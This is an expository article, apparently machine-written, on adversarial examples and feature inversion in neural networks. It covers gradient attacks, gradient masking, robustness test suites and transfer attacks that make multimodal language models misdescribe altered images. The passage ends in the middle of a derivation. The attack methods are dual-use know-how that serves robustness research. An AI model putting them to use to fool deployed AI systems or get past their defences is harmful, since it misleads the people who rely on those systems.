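# Adversarial Examples and Why Feature Inversion Excludes Them

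## What are adversarial examples and feature inversion?

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change what a neural network computes from it. Neural networks are the layered, trainable functions behind modern image recognition, and most research on adversarial examples concerns images. Feature inversion is a way to learn what a network's internal numbers preserve about a picture. A researcher takes the numbers the network computes for one picture and searches for a picture that produces the same numbers. Without restrictions, this search tends to end at an adversarial input, from which a person can learn little or nothing.

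### Layers, representations and gradients

A digital colour photograph is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give its red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Programmers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier turns this list into a list of scores, one per category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. In a neural network the computation runs through a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. For an image x and layers φ₁ to φ_K, the whole network is

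φ_K( … φ₂(φ₁(x)) … )

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each, and replaces negative results with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a toy network with two inputs and three units in its first hidden layer. For the input (0, 1), the weighted sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the layer outputs (1, 0, 1).

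The vector of activations at any chosen layer is the *representation* of the input, written Φ(x). AlexNet, a 2012 classifier used in many of the early experiments, takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Its representation has 4,096 numbers at each of the two layers before the last and 1,000 at the last, one for each category.

Training sets the network's weights. A training program measures the network's error on labelled images with a *loss* function, then computes how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The list of these rates is the *gradient*, which the backpropagation algorithm finds by working backwards through the layers. The same method can hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value of the image. This gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per colour value. A program that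 repeatedly nudges the image along it can push the network's output, or any representation, in a chosen direction. This procedure is the basic tool for both making adversarial examples and inverting representations.

### Defining an adversarial example

Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is a second image

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

for which the network's label differs from its label for x, or for which Φ(x′) lies far from Φ(x). The added pattern δ is the *perturbation*, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the upper limit on its size. The double bars stand for a *norm*, a rule that gives a list of numbers a single size.

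Most definitions mention only the label, including the one in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019). The wider definition also covers attacks on internal layers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the *feature adversary*, an adversarial example that gives one image the internal representation of another. They altered a source image to bring its representation as close as possible to that of a guide image, without changing any colour value by more than 10 steps out of 255. In a test on 100 random pairs, with a 4,096-number layer as the target, the network gave the altered source the guide's label in 95% of cases, although the search did not use labels.

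Attacks that aim only to change the label also change the representation. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that, at the last convolutional layer, many adversarial images had moved away from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved towards real images of the target class.

Two norms account for much of the literature:

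- the l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value;
- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary straight-line distance.

Under the l∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3%. The l2 norm sets no separate limit on individual values. If all 154,587 values of an AlexNet input shift by 8/255, the change has an l2 size of about 12.3. Turning a black square of seven by seven pixels white is a change anyone can see, and it has nearly the same l2 size, about 12.1.

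A norm is therefore only a stand-in for what people can see. Huang and colleagues' definition requires a human judge to give x and x′ the same label. An automatic search cannot easily consult a judge at every step, so it usually relies on a small norm, which is an imperfect substitute. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation of a picture, which is almost invisible but large in norm. In the experiments of *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people picked the most similar images, and their picks could differ from a ranking by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes.

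The broadest evidence comes from a behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), which found that no pixel norm of this family matched human perception. Neither did structural similarity, an older measure of image quality, or distance between network representations. The last result is relevant to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance between two images' activations in a network. LPIPS has an advantage over plain distance because its designers fitted its weights to human judgements of similarity. Pixel norms have nevertheless been the usual choice, appearing in 27 of the 32 papers on attacks that the behavioural study surveyed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents separate attacks for three of these norms and leaves open which is best.

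### Discovery

Research on deliberately deceiving classifiers began in computer security, where spammers had long disguised their messages to get past filters. Security researchers call this *evasion*, as in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a retrospective on ten years of such work. Early evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and a few related kinds. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues published a gradient method for any classifier with a differentiable score in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (archived online in 2017). The method alters a sample step by step to lower its "malicious" score, while keeping it within a maximum distance of the original.

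The researchers first tried the attack on handwritten digits, against a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The program turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7", though it only weakly resembled a 7. For a practical test, they used detectors for malware in PDF files. An attacker cannot easily delete parts of a PDF without breaking it, so the program could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past the linear detector almost every time. An attacker who had never seen the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score was almost flat for many malicious files and the gradient gave the search no direction. The attack worked much better once the researchers added a term that drew the search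 towards legitimate files.

In this work, distance represented the attacker's effort, and the changes didn't have to be invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) added that requirement and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Its method searched for the smallest perturbation, in the l2 norm, that produced a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on every image tried in every network studied. AlexNet labelled every image in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 colour steps.

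A change's direction evidently matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples carry over between networks. They trained networks on two separate halves of the digit data and tested each on images altered to fool another. With the perturbations at their original size, images made for a network trained on one half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. That gap is too wide to be explained by chance quirks of a single training run.

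### Feature inversion and activation maximisation

Feature inversion starts from a target representation Φ₀, usually the representation Φ(x₀) of a known image x₀, and looks for an input that matches it:

x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) applied this to AlexNet. The method starts with an image of random noise. At each of several hundred steps, it computes the image's representation, finds the gradient of the distance to Φ₀ with respect to the pixels, and moves the image slightly down that gradient. It also minimises a penalty on unnatural-looking images. Because the search starts from noise, anything in the final image must come from Φ₀, the network or the penalty. Inversion is meant to show what a layer retains about an image and what it discards.

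Activation maximisation has a different aim. It needs no target image. The researcher chooses one unit i of the representation and looks for an input that drives it as high as possible:

x* = argmax [Φ(x)]ᵢ

Activation maximization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, which is meant to show what the unit responds to. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) includes such an image for AlexNet's "tree frog" unit. An inversion can in principle match its target perfectly and stop, but an activation may keep rising as the pixels grow more extreme, so activation maximization needs a limit on their range.

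A simpler variant picks the strongest examples from a collection of real images. Szegedy and colleagues used it to test whether single units have a special meaning. They compared the images that most activated one unit with those that most activated a random mixture of units. Both groups looked equally coherent, so the researchers doubted that single units are the right thing to inspect. Inversion avoids this problem because it uses the whole representation.

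Any input whose representation equals Φ₀, or nearly equals it, is a *preimage* of Φ₀. The original image is one, and there are usually many others, partly because no continuous function can map 154,587 dimensions into 1,000 without sending different inputs to the same output. A classifier should also give the same answer for a fox in sunlight and a fox in shade, so it can discard the difference while computing that answer.

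Mahendran and Vedaldi treat the variety of preimages as evidence about the network. They inverted the same representation from 24 random starts and, except under the strongest penalty, the resulting images matched the target about equally well. In their 2014 experiments, inversions of a flamingo picture from the deepest layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. A preimage that resembles the network's training data is a *natural preimage*. The distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² does not favour natural preimages over others.

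### The data manifold

If every possible image is a point in a vast input space, photographs occupy a minute part of it, since randomly coloured pixels in practice never form a photograph. Researchers commonly assume that this part is thin and has far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and they call it the *data manifold*. One can picture it as a crumpled two-dimensional sheet of paper in a large three-dimensional hall. Moving along the sheet corresponds to changes such as a bird turning its head or a cloud covering the sun, and each step gives another plausible photograph. A step off the sheet, however short, gives an image that no camera would take. This picture is an idealisation, and nobody can write down the manifold's exact shape. Training examples lie on or near the manifold, and Biggio and colleagues observed that training does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions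 without data. Wiyatno and colleagues report several explanations of adversarial examples, and a common one is that the perturbation pushes an image off the manifold.

### The puzzle

Inversion gave reassuring results about what networks preserve. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that AlexNet's first few layers are close to an invertible code of the image, and that all the convolutional layers retain a photographically faithful version of it, though it gets blurrier in deeper layers. Even inverting the last layer recovered recognisable parts of the image. The reconstruction's representation rarely differed from the original's by more than 20% of the typical distance between the representations of two images.

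The adversarial results are hard to reconcile with this, because a representation that preserves enough detail to rebuild a picture can also change completely under noise that nobody can see. When Sabour and colleagues inverted the higher-layer representations of their feature adversaries, the reconstructions resembled the guide image, even though a person could find no trace of it in the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed the apparent contradiction in 2014 and attributed it to a kind of noise that natural images very rarely contain.

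## How are adversarial perturbations computed, and why do such small ones suffice?

An attacker can search for an adversarial example in two ways. One is to fix the maximum perturbation size, ε, and look for the perturbation within that limit that raises the network's loss the most. The other is to fix the outcome, such as a particular wrong label, and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Both are optimisation problems, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, makes them practical to solve.

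An attack can be *untargeted*, succeeding if the network gives any wrong label, or *targeted*, succeeding only if the network gives a label t that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that papers proposing an attack usually report targeted results, while papers proposing a defence report untargeted ones, since in each case that is the stronger claim. The choice matters most on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many of them similar. An untargeted attack can succeed there by making the network label a German shepherd as a Doberman, so Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet.

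### The penalised search

The method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 looks for the smallest perturbation. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and n is the number of colour values, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition keeps every colour value within its valid range. The first is awkward for a gradient method, because a label jumps from one category to another and has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore replaced it with a penalty:

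minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here L(x + δ, t) is the loss when t counts as the correct answer, so it is small when the network is confident in t. The constant c sets the penalty on distortion. Raising c keeps the image closer to the original, but if c is too high, the label may not change. The program solves the problem for several values of c and, of the images that get the label t, keeps the one closest to the original. For each value it runs L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves.

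This procedure would find the smallest adversarial perturbation if the loss were convex, or shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest perturbation. The search is also slow because each image needs many gradient computations for each value of c.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at the original image. For small perturbations, a straight-line approximation to the loss is

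L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Under an l∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. One can therefore maximise each term of the sum separately, by setting δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. The result is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|, the largest that any perturbation within the limit can produce as long as the approximation holds. Every colour value moves by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, because the l∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value. Under an l2 limit, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, ε g/‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes the targeted attack, in which the program computes the loss for the label t and subtracts the step.

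In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change with ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. It mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but nearly every pixel in these images is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily.

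### Projected gradient descent

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. An obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, under the name *projected gradient descent* (PGD). With an l∞ budget it works as follows:

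1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every colour value by α, a fraction of ε, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to that limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
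5. Restart from a new random point, and at the end keep the image with the highest loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) )

where Π stands for the projection. The method climbs the loss, and the word "descent" in its name comes from treating the climb as a descent on the negative loss.

The restarts guard against a run that gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how serious this risk is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images. The runs ended at many separate points, and the directions from one to another were close to perpendicular, but the losses at these points were almost the same. So an image has very many adversarial versions within the budget, in nearly unrelated directions, and a gradient search reaches one of them from almost any starting point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no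 attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network to resist perturbations and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of 8 colour levels. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

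### The Carlini–Wagner objective

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, goes back to looking for the smallest perturbation. Its l2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

with h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′) is the list of *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities in its last step, the softmax. The difference inside h measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score, so it is negative once the target is ahead. The number κ is the lead that the attacker wants. With κ = 0, the term stops influencing the search as soon as the label has changed.

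The attack keeps each colour value in the valid range of 0 to 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), so it can adjust the wᵢ freely. It uses binary search to look for the smallest c that still produces the target label.

The choice of h affects how much distortion an attack needs. The paper compares seven objectives on handwritten digits, and the best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst, the cross-entropy loss used in earlier attacks. Cross-entropy depends on the network's output probabilities, which barely change while the network assigns the right answer a high probability. The average gradient of this loss was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c could balance the loss against the distortion all the way from one to the other.

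On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the l∞ version of the attack succeeded on every image. The average change was 0.004 for an untargeted attack, which is one colour step out of 255. It was 0.006 for a random target label and 0.01 for the least likely label.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained such results with an argument about the simplest possible classifier, one that computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. A perturbation changes this score by w·δ. Under an l∞ budget the most effective choice is δ = ε · sign(w), and the change in the score is then

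ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The budget limits each input separately and does not become tighter as n grows, so the change in the score can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some of them positive and some negative, and let ε be 1/255, a single colour step. The aligned perturbation moves the score by

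150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Each input contributes only about 0.00004, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the perturbation has random signs instead, most of them cancel. The typical size of a sum of n random terms grows only with the square root of n, which gives

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The two perturbations change every colour value by the same amount, so they are equally large in both the l∞ and the l2 norm, but the aligned one shifts the score 388 times as much. If the score is the log-odds between two classes, the aligned perturbation's shift of 5.9 is enough to turn 95% confidence in one class into 95% confidence in the other. The other perturbation's shift of 0.015 would change that initial 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

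This explains why a network can still classify digits correctly under heavy random noise but not under a faint adversarial pattern. It also implies that training on noisy images should give little protection, since random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this by training a maxout network on digits with every pixel randomly changed by ±ε. FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise.

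The change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, only if the average size of the weights stays about the same when n increases. If doubling n halved that average, the extra inputs would not help the attacker.

A neural network is built largely from weighted sums. Designers favour units that replace negative results with zero because they make training easier, and these units are linear on each side of zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the network's logits followed lines made of a few straight pieces. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports a similar test on 1,000 digits and 1,000 small photographs. Along the straight path from each image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network,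 whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. FGSM caused errors on 55.4% of the digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%.

Depth can amplify the effect. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which each layer of AlexNet can stretch a small change. The factors ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product over all eight layers is about 790,000. This is only an upper bound and does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but it allows a faint change in the pixels to become a large change in the representation.

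### Where the linear account falls short

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but there is good evidence that it is incomplete. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM's single step would be the best possible attack. In the targeted tests on Inception v3, however, FGSM produced a randomly chosen label for only 2% of the images, while an iterated version did so for 99%.

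*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's basic assumption directly. A network whose units are linear on each side of zero divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The researchers computed which regions lie along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The two images were in different regions, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. It does falsify a strict version, in which both images share one linear region. But a path made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight overall, as the correlations above 0.9 suggest, so the result doesn't rule out the looser claim that networks are roughly linear over short distances.

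Other observations are harder to reconcile with any linear account. Such an account requires a harmful perturbation to have a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss, but Mądry and colleagues found some with a negative one. They also found that the perturbations matched the gradient less as the budget grew. Some attacks do not rely on adding up many tiny changes. Akhtar and Mian describe one that alters a single pixel. It starts with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour, and improves them by a process modelled on evolution, using only the network's output probabilities. It reportedly fooled three networks on 71% of the images tested.

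The argument shows that, for given weights, small changes can add up. Its largest gap is that it does not explain why training settles on weights that make this possible, or whether the patterns that an attack exploits carry any information about the label. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image. A network's vulnerability is therefore not mathematically inevitable and results from how people build and train it.

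### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples that fool one network can also fool another, a property called *transferability*. This allows a *black-box* attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the target's weights. The attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and submits the altered image to the target. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the target's weights.

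In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, adversarial examples transferred best between networks trained on the same images. One such network mislabelled 26% of the images made to fool another with different layer sizes, and 98% after the researchers enlarged the perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a linear account of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If harmful perturbations lie in a broad range of directions rather than in tiny pockets, two networks with similar gradients will share many of them. The argument is that networks trained on the same task should have similar gradients because they all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data. The account also predicts that networks will agree on the wrong label. In a test on digits made to fool a maxout network, when a linear classifier also erred, it chose the same wrong digit as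 the maxout network 84.6% of the time. An RBF network that erred did so 54.3% of the time. Errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so even the RBF network, which is designed to be far from linear, showed considerable agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis does not explain every error that transfers.

Transfer can fail when the training methods differ. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network barely affected the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, reducing its accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0%. Between ordinary networks, perturbations can transfer even when the models are surprisingly different. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) computed perturbations for 100 images on ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, and tested the images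 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and other multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The average success rates were 66% and 75% in two sets of tests.

### Masked gradients

Although a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, a failed one is only weak evidence that the network is robust, because a better attack might have worked. Much of the early research on defences put too much weight on failed attacks.

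Defensive distillation is the classic case. The defender trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce its probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature" such as 100 before the softmax, and the finished network omits the division. This defense reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attributes the apparent security to rounding. The second network had learned to produce logits roughly 100 times as large to compensate for the division. Without the division, its probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss rounded to exactly zero. The attacks therefore had no gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still existed. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works with logits, succeeded on every image with only slightly more distortion than it needed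 without the defense.

Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on it. They distinguished several causes and found a way round each:

- Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image. The attacker runs the real filter in the forward direction and, when computing the gradient, replaces it with a smooth approximation. Since the filter's output resembles its input, it is often enough to pretend that the filter does nothing.
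- Some defences alter the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long optimisation loop on the input, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

These techniques defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They reduced the accuracy of four of the seven to 0%.

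Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack does better than an iterative one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, an attack allowed perturbations of any size still fails on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, and allowing larger perturbations brings no more successes. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that it isn't proof because the signs do not cover every form of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had warned.

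### Standard tests and adaptive attacks

One response was to standardise the test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their version starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if progress has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far. It also offers another loss,

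−(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where y is the correct label and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If all the logits become 100 times as large, numerator and denominator grow together and the loss stays the same, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.

The AutoAttack test suite runs this PGD with each of the two losses, along with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The user has no settings to adjust, which removes one way of making an attack weak by accident.

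Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. The exception differed by 0.03 points. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero. The measured accuracy can also depend heavily on the loss. A model for small photographs had 89% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but 0% when PGD used the new loss.

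A defence called k-winners-take-all shows why the suite needs a variety of attacks. At each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is almost useless. Its designers had reported an accuracy of 52.4% under attack. FAB found no adversarial examples, and the two versions of PGD reduced the accuracy to 40% and 32%. Square Attack, which doesn't need a gradient, reduced it to 20%, and the whole suite reduced it to 18.5%. A black-box attack outperforming white-box ones is one of the warning signs from 2018.

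Even so, a fixed suite can't anticipate every defence. Researchers design an *adaptive attack* for a particular defence after studying how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some test of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen of them, including k-winners-take-all, and got past them all with well-known tools. The original tests had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. Against defences that try to detect adversarial inputs, they often succeeded with feature adversaries, which imitate the internal representation of a normal image. Croce and Hein likewise describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, a role it has kept. *AGFT* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models more robust, still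 names AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack among the methods for measuring robustness.

### Tests on current models

Multimodal language models are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a dog when given an altered photograph of a panda through their ordinary web pages. Attackers can't compute gradients for these commercial models, so they rely on transfer. They usually alter a source image until several open networks give it nearly the same representation as a target image. Open models can be attacked more directly. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes gradients only through the image encoder, ignoring the language model.

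The most demanding of the recent tests is in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which used 1,000 pairs of source and target images and asked the models to describe what they saw. Under its strictest criterion, an attack succeeded only if a score of similarity to the target reached 0.9. The success rates against the versions of three models that reason before answering were:

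| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| FOA-Attack | 0.8% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 2.1% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| FRA-Attack (the paper's own) | 3.3% | 15.0% | 4.6% |

Someone testing Claude Opus 4.6 with only M-Attack would have rated it nearly six times as secure as it proved against FRA-Attack. The strict success criterion, a similarity score of at least 0.9, also leaves out partial successes. Under FRA-Attack, the average score was 0.42 for GPT-5.4, 0.46 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, so many descriptions moved partway towards the target without reaching 0.9.

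Other evaluations report much higher rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for the newer Claude 4.7. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the attacks and tests differ, and the 0.9 threshold probably explains much of the gap. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its attack sometimes succeeded against each of them. It succeeded slightly more often when the source and target images were already similar.

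## Why does unconstrained inversion return adversarial inputs?

Feature inversion and the feature adversary minimise the same distance between representations. Let x_s be a source image, where an attack starts, and x_g a guide image, whose representation is the target. Inversion looks for

x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_g)‖²

among all possible images. Sabour and colleagues defined their feature adversary as the solution of

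x* = argmin ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

Unconstrained inversion and an adversarial attack minimize the same feature distance, but the attack also limits how far the image may move from the source. In practice, inversion usually starts from noise, while an attack starts from a photograph. But the distance has no term for how natural the image looks, so minimizing it doesn't favour natural images over adversarial ones.

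Removing the limit on how far the image can move often makes no visible difference. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from one photograph and minimised the distance between its representation and that of a second, target photograph. They used the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 and set no limit on how much the image could change. With an ordinarily trained network, the final image had nearly the target's representation but tended to look almost identical to the starting photograph. They call the procedure representation inversion, its usual name, but it had produced feature adversaries. When they added a limit in the l2 norm, the search could still get close to the target's representation without moving far from the starting photograph.

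### A two-variable example

A toy representation with two inputs and one output shows how this happens. Let

Φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₂

and suppose that all natural data have x₂ = 0. On natural data the representation is then simply x₁. If the target is 1, the only natural preimage is (1, 0), but every other point on the line x₁ + 10x₂ = 1 is also a preimage.

Start gradient descent at (0, 0). The gradient of the squared distance (Φ − 1)² is 2(Φ − 1) times (1, 10), so each step moves x₂ ten times as far as x₁. The direction never changes, and the search continues along it until it meets the line of preimages. If x₁ has moved by t by then, x₂ has moved by 10t, and

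t + 10 · 10t = 1, so t = 1/101

The search therefore ends at about (0.0099, 0.099). It matches the target exactly after moving about 0.1, while the natural preimage was 1 away. Anyone who judges the endpoint by x₁, the only value that varies in natural data, will take it for a 0.

If the search instead starts at the natural point (2, 0), whose representation is 2, the same calculation gives an endpoint near (1.99, −0.099). This endpoint still looks like 2, but its representation is 1. Neither value has changed by more than 0.1, so the endpoint is a feature adversary for a budget of 0.1, even though the search didn't limit how far the values could change.

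The search fails differently when it starts away from the data. From (3, −2), it ends near (3.18, −0.22), which also has a representation of 1 but isn't close to any natural data. Most of that point's x₁ value comes from the arbitrary start.

The problem is caused by the coefficient of x₂, which is 10. If it were 0.1, the search from (0, 0) would end at about (0.99, 0.099), close to the natural preimage. Training doesn't reliably make this coefficient small, because x₂ is always zero in the data, and a coefficient of 10, 0 or −50 therefore produces the same outputs on every training example. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe classifiers in general as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them. Photographs do vary a little in most directions, so training constrains a real network somewhat more than in this example, but only weakly in directions where photographs vary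 slightly.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The same reasoning applies to a network with many inputs and outputs. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each entry of the representation changes with each colour value. The gradient of half the squared distance is

Jᵀ(Φ(x) − Φ₀)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions in the input space and a sensitivity s for each one. A step of length 1 in such a direction moves the representation by s.

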